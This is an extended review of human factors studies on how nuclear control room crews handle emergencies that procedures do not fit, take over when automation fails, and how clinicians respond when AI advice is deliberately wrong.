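Counting the good and bad advice that crews reject measures their reliance on the system more directly than questionnaires do, and a plant should keep separate counts for routine and unusual events. Questionnaires can then help explain the counts. For example, an operator who rejects a lot of good advice may distrust the software, or may feel sure of finding the fault without it. More information about the software's reliability might help a distrustful operator, while a confident one may need practice on faults that are hard to diagnose alone.

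## Handling emergencies that the guidance does not fit

A written emergency procedure is also a kind of advice. Its writers worked out the steps in advance, the steps are usually right, and a crew can normally follow them without knowing what has broken. But the writers can call for checks only on the readings they thought of, and they usually call for each check only once. If the event does not match what they expected, the crew has to vet the procedure while using it.

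### Leaks that the procedures did not fully cover

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, examined whether crews in such events need to do more than read and carry out the steps. Eleven licensed crews from each of two plants took part, using their own plant's training simulator. Some were working shift crews, and others were made up of administrative staff who keep their licenses current. Most crews had four or five members. The researchers analyzed 38 runs of two emergencies, each in two versions.

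In one emergency, high-pressure water from the reactor leaked into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown and can't withstand such pressure. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The tank burst and released radiation there, so the event looked like an ordinary leak inside containment. Meanwhile, the rising pressure broke the residual heat removal system, and reactor water escaped outside containment.

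The other emergency began with a loss of feedwater, which the steam generators need to carry heat away from the reactor. While the crew tried to restore feedwater, the procedure required them to open and then close a relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The indicator showed that the valve had closed, but the valve kept leaking.

| Emergency | Runs | Gap in the procedures | Result |
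|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into the low-pressure system, where a pipe breaks | 11 | A step asked crews to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how | 8 crews traced all the symptoms to one leak |
| The same leak, but a heat exchanger breaks | 9 | A suitable procedure existed, but 8 crews had no authorized route to it | All 9 found the problem in the low-pressure system, and 5 identified the broken heat exchanger |
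| Feedwater fails and does not return | 8 | No guidance on the leaking relief valve | 5 crews recognized the leak |
| Feedwater fails and then returns | 10 | No guidance on the leaking valve, and later steps would undo the recovery | 5 of the 7 crews that had the leak suspected it |

The gap in the second version came from timing. At one step in the procedure for ordinary leaks, crews had to check for radiation in the auxiliary building, next to containment. Finding it would have sent them to the right procedure. Six crews reached this step before any radiation had entered the building, so they correctly answered "no" and moved on. When the radiation arrived, no rule required them to go back. Two other crews took a different branch and never reached the step.

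These crews had to find the leak from indirect evidence. The reactor was losing water so fast that an ordinary leak should have raised the pressure and humidity in containment, and five of the nine crews noticed that it had not. They concluded that it was not an ordinary leak before they had any positive sign of trouble elsewhere. They would have missed this clue if they had checked only the readings that fit an ordinary leak.

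Equally qualified crews could see the same symptoms and reach different conclusions. In the first version, an early alarm pointed to the low-pressure system, but six of the 11 crews missed it among the other alarms. Four of the six later got a phone call from an instructor playing a worker in the auxiliary building, which gave them the answer or a strong clue. Of the two crews that got no such call, one stopped to list everything that could feed the burst tank, checked the alarm printout and found the alarm it had missed. The other never located the leak.

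### Steps that crews had to reinterpret or skip

Crews also needed to understand the plant to answer questions that looked routine. At one step, they had to say whether the pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing", and a "no" sent them back to the beginning of the procedure. The question is meant to detect a broken steam or feedwater line. In 12 runs the pressure was falling when crews reached the step, but mostly because they were cooling the plant themselves. Nine of these crews treated the pressure as stable and went on, as their training allowed. A literal answer would have delayed them while the leak continued.

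One crew got caught in a loop between two procedures. The pumps were adding water slightly faster than it leaked out, so the pressure rose, and the procedure for leaks sent the crew to another one that turned most of the pumps off. The pressure then fell, and the second procedure sent the crew back to the first. The second time around, the shift technical advisor realized they would never reach the cooldown procedure this way and suggested leaving a pump off, so that the pressure would be falling at the critical step. The crew agreed. An expert on the guidelines later told Roth and colleagues that it would have been better to turn the pumps back on and ignore the instruction to switch procedures. Both solutions departed from the written steps, and the crew could recognize the loop without knowing which solution was better.

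In the version where feedwater returned, the crews went back to the procedure they had been using before feedwater was lost. One step was to close the valves through which they were now feeding the steam generators. All eight crews that worked through this procedure left the valves open. Rejecting this step was easy because they had just opened those valves and knew why.

A later step was to start safety injection, in which emergency pumps force water into the reactor, if the pressurizer's pressure was below a set limit. Seven crews reached this step with the pressure below the limit, and all decided not to inject. Five were right, because the pressure had dropped as the plant cooled, and injection could have made them lose the feedwater again. The other two still had a leaking relief valve and needed the injection.

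All seven decisions rested on a reasonable explanation, and several crews first checked for other signs of a leak. But the crews made the same decision at this step whether or not there was a leak, so their judgment there did not distinguish the two situations. Some of the five crews that decided correctly had helped earlier, when they suspected the valve and closed a second valve behind it. One of the two mistaken crews started injection later, when another measurement crossed its limit. In the other, everyone except the supervisor knew the scenario in advance, and they supplied readings without interpreting them. That supervisor had not found the leak when the run ended.

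Crews can also follow a procedure more strictly than its writers intended. When feedwater did not return, a caution allowed crews to start safety injection if "conditions degrade". Only four of the eight crews read it aloud, and none mentioned it when they discussed what to do. Waiting may have been the right choice, because injection could have delayed the return of feedwater. One supervisor weighed the two problems and decided that the core was still safe and feedwater should come first. But six crews said afterward that they thought they had to wait for an explicit limit.

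### Does following a procedure require diagnosis?

Roth and colleagues conclude that crews following procedures still need to understand the plant, at least in difficult events. In all four versions, crews had to explain what the plant was doing before they could tell whether a step applied or whether their path through the procedures would help. Understanding the plant also helped them catch their own mistakes. In the loss-of-feedwater runs, three crews missed an instruction to change procedures. Each noticed within two steps, on reaching an instruction to verify an automatic action that they knew had not occurred.

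Rewriting the procedures can fix some of these gaps. Newer guidelines include the missing link to the right leak procedure, and the plant corrected a wording error that one crew discovered. Timing problems are harder to fix because the same fault can develop at many speeds and crews read at different speeds. Writers could tell crews to keep checking for radiation after they pass the step, but the writers would have to know which of hundreds of questions need repeated checking.

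A stronger objection is that emergency procedures only have to prevent core damage, not be the best response to every fault. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that crews who followed the procedures by rote in these events would eventually have prevented it. By then, though, the reactor would have lost a large amount of water. Diagnosis therefore helped limit the harm, but these runs do not show that it was needed to protect the core.

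The researchers also chose these events because the procedures did not fit them, so the results don't show how often procedures fail to fit an emergency. They rely on investigations of real incidents as evidence that this happens at all. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) cites two reviews of significant operating events, most of which included atypical conditions.

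Crews also succeeded less often than the summary by Roth and colleagues suggests. They say about 10 percent of crews had difficulty, which corresponds to one crew in each version. But three of the eight crews never recognized the leaking valve when feedwater stayed off, and three of the 11 did not fully trace the other leak when the pipe broke. About 10 percent is a fair estimate of the share of crews that did worst, but it is too low for the share that failed to work out what was wrong.

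### Two broken steam generators

Andersen and colleagues looked for biases that might explain such failures. They reanalyzed recordings from 2014, when five licensed crews of three to five people worked through two emergencies on Halden's full-scope simulator. An expert had scored each crew's handling of the main tasks from 1 to 5.

The first emergency was a harder form of the broken-tube example. A small leak began in steam generator 2, and then a tube in generator 3 broke, at first partly and later completely. The crew needed to isolate both generators. But a large rupture can raise the radiation readings on neighboring generators, an effect that operators call "shine", so shine from generator 3 could have explained the readings on generator 2. The procedures did not require the crew to rule out shine.

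All five crews tried early on to get water samples that could settle the question, but four gave up after they entered the emergency procedures. Two of them sent a worker to take samples and never asked for the results. A third learned of the second leak only because an experimenter, playing a field worker, decided to call and report it. In the fourth, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times that they test generator 2, but the supervisor disagreed and did not act on the suggestion.

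The remaining crew kept asking about generator 2 until it had an answer, then isolated that generator. Its members spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators", while other crews soon talked about a single one. Some of those crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking, blaming shine first for the readings on generator 3 and later for those on generator 2, but they still treated only one as broken.

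Andersen and colleagues see this as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount evidence against it. That explanation fits the abandoned samples quite well. But shine is common, and the pressure in generator 2 was steady for long periods, so a crew could have reasoned carefully and still been wrong. The crews' clearest failure was to stop seeking a measurement they had themselves thought worth having.

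In the other emergency, reactor water again leaked into the residual heat removal system, and there was a smaller leak elsewhere. The procedures did not include locating the leaks. Two crews tried hard to find them, one made a limited attempt, and two did not try. The crews that searched worked through the procedures about as fast as the others, so searching apparently did not slow them much.

The scores below are averages across the tasks in each emergency.

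| Crew | Two broken steam generators | Leak into the low-pressure system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

Crew 5, which had found both broken generators, scored highest for identifying the main leak in the second emergency. It then got the lowest possible score for cooling the plant, possibly because it was repeating one procedure while starting another. Crews that were good at finding a fault were not always good at handling it, and a plant would rank its crews quite differently depending on which event it used to judge them.

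Andersen and colleagues have thinner evidence for the other bias they propose, which is that operators misapplied expertise from their home plants, which differed from the simulated one. For example, some crews may have decided not to search for the leak because that would have been the best choice at home. Nobody tested the same crews on a simulator of their own plant, so this is a guess. The researchers also suggest that the procedures made confirmation bias worse, since crews abandoned their samples after opening the procedures. But the rupture grew and the workload rose during the same period, and no crew faced the event without procedures. Andersen and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory, which seems right because they studied five crews and knew the crews' scores before comparing their behavior.

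### When the instruments show false values

The instruments in these experiments were mostly accurate, apart from the relief valve's indicator. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes four scenarios on Idaho's full-scope simulator in which indicators showed normal values while the plant was losing coolant, as they might if an attacker had taken control of the displays. The pilot had only one crew, with two operators instead of the usual five or so. It can illustrate what might happen but can't establish how crews respond.

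The operators kept the core cool in every scenario. Adams (2019), in slides with the same title, adds that the plant's automation sometimes acted before the operators did, so the outcome doesn't measure their own skill. Eye tracking showed that they looked near the false displays, but not whether they recognized the values as false. When they talked through the scenarios afterward, they remarked that some indicators had seemed wrong and joked that one scenario could have been a cyberattack.

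The two participants' ratings of workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indicators. This means very little with only two people, especially since they always met the true indicators first, while they were still learning where to find things on the panels. On the first day they tried to diagnose each fault, but later they just followed the procedures, which they considered more realistic. They told Adams and colleagues that their job was to keep the plant safe by following procedures, and that diagnosis generally waits until the plant is stable.

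That seems to contradict the 1994 study, where crews diagnosed constantly. Crew size may explain part of the difference. Two operators who must read the procedure and work every panel have little time to investigate a suspicious reading, and Adams and colleagues suggest that a larger crew could have looked into the discrepancies. The operators may also have been describing their official duties rather than what they do in practice, since the crews in the other experiments formed explanations without being asked.

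A procedure also doesn't protect the crew against false readings that lead them to the wrong procedure. In this pilot, following the steps and relying on automatic protection was enough. Adams proposes that future experiments try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure, which would be a much better test.

### What crews did when they recovered

Several habits were associated with better performance in these studies, but no one assigned crews to use them. The habits may have helped crews recover, or crews that already understood the fault may have found those habits easier to follow.

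**Stating a rival explanation.** When the pipe broke in the 1994 study, five crews started with an implausible explanation. Three of them later found a better one, each time from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. This result is more encouraging for second checkers than those of the flight experiments, though it comes from only three crews. The Halden runs show that thinking of an explanation is not enough. Nearly every crew considered a leak in generator 2, but only one kept pursuing the reading that would confirm it. A crew could make such a reading harder to forget by writing down each measurement it has requested and reading out the list at every briefing.

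**Pausing to compare readings.** The crew that found the missed alarm on a printout had stopped for what its supervisor called a conference. At Halden, the lower-scoring crews in the second emergency tended not to wait for an action to take effect, so they chose their next procedure based on misleading readings. But crew 5 held frequent briefings in both emergencies and did well in only one.

Six crews in the 1994 study split up, with one group looking for the leak while the other continued with the procedures. They reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that switched back and forth between the two jobs. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the crews that split up came from one plant and most of the others came from a second. The gap was only 8 minutes at the first plant and 24 minutes at the second, where just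 two crews had split up. Dividing the work also creates a risk that one group will interfere with the other. In one crew, the group looking for the leak shut off a cooling loop that the other group needed, and the crew avoided trouble because the two groups were talking to each other.

**Keeping the supervisor out of the detail.** In the crews that split up, the supervisor with the procedures usually served as the central contact and heard about major actions before anyone took them. The supervisor of Halden's crew 5 read each procedure through before the crew acted on it, while others read and completed one step at a time. The top-scoring supervisor in each Halden emergency also left out the procedures' notes when reading aloud. That may have kept attention on the larger picture, but copying the habit is risky because such a supervisor might skip text like the caution that allowed crews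 to start safety injection.

Roth and colleagues also rated how well each crew worked together. The four crews with the weakest technical performance scored significantly lower on communication, coordination and adaptability. However, one researcher made all the ratings and already knew how each crew had done from preparing the transcripts. The adaptability score also depended partly on whether crews detected and pursued the main symptoms, so crews that missed the fault were bound to score lower. To test whether teamwork causes recovery, researchers would have to train randomly chosen crews in one of these habits and compare them with other crews on the same fault, using raters who did not know which crews were trained.

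## Taking over when automation fails

Automation can also carry out a task itself while the operator watches. If it fails, the operator has to notice, work out the plant's state and take control, often within minutes.

*Degree of automation* means how much of the sensing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does. When a steam generator tube breaks, software with a low degree of automation might only collect the radiation readings and water levels on one screen. A more automated version names the leaking generator, the next recommends closing that generator's valves and waits for consent, and the most automated closes them itself. If the radiation monitor on generator B has drifted, the first version leaves the crew to compare the readings as usual, while the most automated version isolates a healthy generator before the crew has questioned the reading.

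### The lumberjack effect

Many human factors researchers expect a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. As *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes it, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but when it fails, performance drops further than it would have with less automation. A surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should do better than one with a simpler aid until the aid makes an error, and then do worse.

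The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness. According to slides on the National Academies website, this happens because people look less at the process that the automation handles and understand less of what is happening. Researchers call an operator in this state *out of the loop*.

Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be worthwhile. Suppose it prevents one unit of harm in every routine event but adds 50 units in every event where it fails. It does more good than harm as long as it fails in fewer than 1 in 51 events.

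The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which combined 18 studies. Each study had to vary the degree of automation on a task and measure how well people did it. It also had to measure either their performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or their situation awareness beforehand. Across the studies, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness.

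Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Two of the four used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched it. The third used air traffic controllers and the fourth used airline pilots. In the paper's table of the four, only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for performance on the main task after the automation failed, and it shows no significant effect.

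For the pilots, who took part in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, the table gives only the benefit of correct advice. Wrong advice hurt them more when the aid recommended a response than when it only located the ice. This is the lumberjack pattern in professionals on a realistic simulator, so the evidence on professionals is mixed as well as limited.

The effect also appeared in a process control microworld at Idaho National Laboratory. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. They spent about ten hours heating water and mixing a fictional chemical for two customers. Everyone worked with each of four arrangements:

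- manual control
- software that proposed a correction and waited for the person to confirm it
- software to which the person could delegate chosen sections of the process
- full automation.

Each 20-minute run included two changes in customer orders and two faults. In some faults, the automation failed and the person had to override it. In others, a pump slowly lost flow without any explicit indication. More automation improved performance during the order changes but led to worse performance and poorer situation awareness during the faults. People who had to confirm each correction still handled faults well, though they gained less from the automation in routine work. This is encouraging for advisory systems, since confirming a correction is a form of vetting, but most of these people had never run a plant.

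### Searching for crews out of the loop

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the effect in Halden's records, starting with the 2009 experiment. In that experiment, a software agent started up the plant and paused whenever it encountered a fault it could not handle. They expected so much automation to push crews out of the loop.

During the runs, a process expert used buttons to mark when a crew lost track of events and when it caught up again. Jamieson and Skraaning combined these marks with situation awareness scores, task performance, videos, simulator logs and interviews, and searched for unusually poor results. Of 144 cases, they classed 127 as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance loss they had expected was absent.

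This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for unusual cases can find a crew that lost track completely but will miss a small decline that affects every crew. In what appears to be the same experiment, crews with the agent were also worse at detecting problems, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

A second reanalysis raised doubts about the concept of a degree of automation. For an experiment in 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the automatic devices did. In one formula, they counted the actions of controllers, protections and automatic programs and subtracted the times operators did the work by hand. In others, they used how long each device was active. The formulas disagreed, and almost any ranking of the scenarios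 was possible.

Airlines have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not fit on a single scale. Degree of automation is easiest to define when researchers vary one aid on one task, as they did in Halden's experiments on automated procedures.

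### Two experiments with automated procedures

Both experiments took place in 2002 and used software that helped operators carry out written procedures. The first ran on a full-scope simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, and the second at Halden. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported the Halden results as a test of the lumberjack effect.

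| | EDF simulator | Halden simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Individuals working alone | Eight licensed crews of three |
| Routine performance | Automation made the work more efficient, F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < 0.014 | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | No significant effect | Rose with automation, F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
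| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | Not reported | More difficulty with automation, F(3, 63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe the EDF participants as "mostly engineers" in one place and as licensed operators in another. The statistics are consistent with six people each working at three degrees of automation. The participants were free to ignore the procedure software. An experiment this small could detect a large benefit in routine work, but its failure to find any harm is weak evidence that there was none.

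The Halden crews worked at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. In each run they spent about 30 minutes on a periodic test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure software could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve to stop the flow. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor trip made the relief system open again, so the stuck valve remained a problem.

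The rise in situation awareness is less certain than it looks. The overall test only just reached the usual threshold for significance, though a separate test for a steady rise gave p = 0.01. The figure of 63 in the statistics also fits an analysis of 22 individual operators better than one of eight crews. Three crew members who have just dealt with the same valve together are not independent cases, and treating them as independent makes a result look stronger than it is.

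### Was it a fair test?

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment could not support that conclusion. Mica Endsley, whose account of situation awareness most of this research uses, added her own criticism in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning responded to both critiques.

The most basic disagreement is about what failed. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that a valve in the plant broke while the procedure software kept working. In their view, a proper test would make the software disappear or recommend a wrong step. Better software could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve, so they were not surprised that more automation did no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the software could not get past the stuck valve, so the crew had to solve the problem. Endsley agreed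 with them on this point because many real automation failures look like that.

Both descriptions are accurate, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had trouble classifying the result. In their 2018 table, they entered it under routine performance and left the column for failures empty. The experiment tested whether crews could step in when automation got stuck. Recognizing that automation is misleading them is harder and matters most for vetting, but the experiment did not test it.

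The criticism of the awareness measure is convincing. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight measurements had been, and the researchers scored how closely these ratings agreed with experts'. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that operators may have worked out by the end of a scenario what they did not understand earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control, and that stopping the simulator to ask questions disturbs the work. Those are good reasons to try another measure, but a rating of importance still doesn't show what operators knew during the fault. The rise in awareness should therefore not count for or against the lumberjack effect.

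Jamieson and Skraaning have a better answer on sample size. With eight crews, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two degrees of automation only if the average difference was about 1.2 times its standard deviation among crews. But they later added equivalent data from two more scenarios, and the effects on response time (p = 0.78) and task performance (p = 0.70) were still far from significant. They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 percent. That figure applies to an effect of a particular size, so they could have missed a smaller one, but a large effect looks unlikely for this task.

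The experiment did not measure routine performance, but this matters less. Without that measure, it could not show whether the Halden crews gained anything from the automation, so it could not show a trade-off. It could still test half of the claim, that people do worse after a failure if they had more automation before it.

The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty rose with the level of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the crews may have been unused to the software, disliked automation or sensed what the researchers expected. Any of these is possible, but a plant that heard the same complaint from eight of its own crews would be unwise to ignore it just because measured performance had not yet suffered.

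Endsley also argued that the confidence intervals for situation awareness overlapped, but as Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out, overlap is a poor test of whether conditions differ when the same people work under all of them. Her concern about surprise is more serious. Every crew met a stuck relief valve in all four runs, so after the first run it had reason to expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomized the order of the conditions and that crews still varied widely in whether and when they closed the block valve. Randomizing keeps the comparison fair, but crews still had more reason to expect the later stuck valves than the first.

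She also argued that one contrary experiment cannot refute the lumberjack effect, because the effect is probabilistic, and competing tasks can strengthen it while a clear display can weaken it. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the model makes universal predictions and that its supporters should either confirm them in realistic settings or change the model. They have a point, because a designer needs to know in advance whether the effect will appear in a particular control room.

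Endsley cited a list of 26 real aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and judged that 58 percent involved people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This shows that the problem occurs among trained professionals, but we can't tell from the list whether a higher degree of automation made it more common, because the list includes no flights that ended safely and no comparison with less automated aircraft.

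Wickens and colleagues have good evidence of the trade-off in simple tasks, mostly among students. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that it is not inevitable, since licensed crews with automated procedures coped with a stuck valve about as well as crews without them. Neither group has tested licensed crews on a full-scope simulator with software that gives wrong advice at several degrees of automation. Until someone does, a plant should not assume that its crews will fail to take over, but it should not rely on them to succeed either.

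Newer work has not settled the matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. High automation and an arrangement in which the operator consents to each action had the best combined effectiveness. But a combined score can hide the trade-off in dispute, because a large gain in routine performance can outweigh worse performance in rare failures.

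### When automation works as designed and still fails

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly. They sort failures into three kinds, which Skraaning describes in detail in his slides. The examples below illustrate each kind using the broken tube.

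| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation itself breaks down because of a programming error, faulty hardware or a loss of power | A bug makes the software name generator B whatever the readings are |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed but misleads or harms, for example because its inputs are wrong | The monitor on B has drifted, and the software applies its rules correctly to a false reading |
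| Breakdown of interaction | The design keeps people from understanding or directing the automation | The software stops using the water levels and does not display the change |

Systemic failures can also arise when two automatic systems work against each other or when one hides a fault in the plant. For instance, a controller that adds water to make up for a leak may hold the level steady, so the level reading doesn't reveal the leak.

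The Boeing 737 MAX crashes combined a systemic failure with a breakdown of interaction. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains the logic of MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. MCAS acted when the sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as those conditions lasted.

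The software did what its designers intended, so this was not an elementary failure, but its input was false. On both flights the sensor showed a dangerously steep angle from the start, but MCAS could not act until the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off. By then the aircraft had taken off, accelerated and climbed normally, which it could hardly have done if the reading were true. Van Paassen and colleagues think a person who could see the reading would have concluded that the sensor had failed. The pilots could not see it because their instruments did not show the angle.

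Boeing expected pilots to deal with an MCAS failure by using an existing checklist for runaway trim. But the bad sensor also set off many other alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were already trying to diagnose those when MCAS pushed the nose down. A designer who counts on people to take over has to consider what other problems the same fault will give them. The revised MCAS acts only if two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once for each steep-angle event.

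Endsley objected that nobody has shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. That is a fair criticism of the classification as a guide to human behavior, but the classification is mainly meant to widen the range of failures that researchers stage, which has been narrow. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated driving and found only two studies that used systemic failures.

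Other researchers would divide the problem differently. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, wants designers to focus on what the crew can see, including whether the automation's data are valid, whether it is nearing a limit and how to intervene. In the case of MCAS, that would have given the pilots much of the information they lacked. Cooke (2024), in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, also includes the organization, since Boeing chose not to draw attention to the new software.

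Cooke also describes an experiment suggesting that what fails does affect how people respond. Teams of three controlled a simulated drone and photographed targets. One member of each team was working with the researchers, playing an AI and making deliberate mistakes. In other trials, part of the display failed. When the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they either kept repeating their request or moved on without the photograph. Some assumed that the mistake was their own, because they were new to the task and thought the AI should know better. Experienced operators might be quicker to suspect the AI.

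### Halden's experiments on hidden failures

Halden has begun to stage systemic failures in HAMMSAT, a small laboratory with a simulator of one small modular reactor, a compact reactor that manufacturers plan to build in factories. According to the NRC, Halden has studied the operation of such reactors with licensed operators since 2018. In HAMMSAT, operators work alone, using the automation and displays that came with the simulator.

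In the scenarios Skraaning describes, part of the plant fails and the automation doesn't detect it. The automation keeps working toward its own goals, masks the fault from the operator and may counteract another automatic system. The researchers want to learn how such failures affect human performance and plant safety, and then test ways to help. Unlike with the stuck valve, the operator has no obvious moment to take over.

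IFE (2024) scheduled a talk on the second HAMMSAT experiment for a Halden meeting in May 2025, and IFE (2025) scheduled one by Skraaning and colleagues called "Making Sense of Automation" for October 2026. The programmes list only titles, not findings. When results appear, they will apply most directly to people who work alone, because a HAMMSAT operator has no colleague to suggest a better explanation, as colleagues did in some of the full-scope emergencies.

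A session in any of these simulators also lasts hours, while a real operator may watch reliable automation for years. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether people will still be able to step in after so long without acting, especially a generation that has only ever monitored. Bye, who works on the Halden project, suggests that language models could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert, which he calls a wild idea. It makes more sense on a training simulator than in a working plant, where it would add a hazard and teach crews to doubt good advice. Practice with wrong diagnoses helped the AutoCAMS students catch later ones.

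## How people perform when they review AI output

Medical researchers have already done something like what Bye suggests for control rooms, giving doctors a mixture of good and bad AI advice and recording which advice they follow. Control room research has few comparable experiments with modern AI. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, looked closely at 25 recent studies, and only 11 involved users in evaluating the system. The most direct evidence therefore comes from medicine and software development.

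### Trauma decisions in about two minutes

Emergency medicine is probably the closest of these settings to an off-normal transient, because information arrives bit by bit and a late decision can be fatal. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 trauma clinicians from six American hospital systems whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each clinician worked alone online through 12 cases based on real patients: three without AI, three with a display that summarized the findings, and six with that display plus recommendations.

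A narrator described each case for an average of 91 seconds, and the clinician then had 30 more seconds to answer. Clinicians could check a recommendation against the spoken report, a vital signs monitor and the display, but they could not examine the patient or order a test. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes, and gave each clinician 12 recommendations, 3 of which were wrong.

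Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone produced no significant gain, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the display with recommendations.

The recommendations may explain only part of the difference in accuracy. They appeared when the narration ended, and in a third of the decisions the clinician had already moved on to the next case. Among final answers that clinicians chose during the narration, 64 percent were right with the recommendation display and 55 percent with the summary display, although the two displays were identical until the narration ended. Some of this gap arises because the count excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected. The rest is probably due to chance or to differences between the cases.

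### Errors planted in a chatbot's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the participants chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

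Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the flawed-advice group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If physicians did as well on those as the error-free group did, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. They had more than 12 minutes per case and could look things up, so lack of time doesn't easily explain the result.

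The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. The training course may have helped physicians, but it did not fully protect them, and the trial had no untrained group for measuring the course's effect.

Experience also helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. As in the AutoCAMS experiments, the wrong suggestions came after a run of correct ones.

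### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many AI systems now cite sources so that people can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

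The physicians could check CORA only against the cited passages, in which software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers told them not to consult colleagues or other sources, and expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which is less than two minutes per question.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent when participants reconsidered their answers with CORA. Some of that gain may have come from simply thinking again, and no group reconsidered without CORA to provide a comparison.

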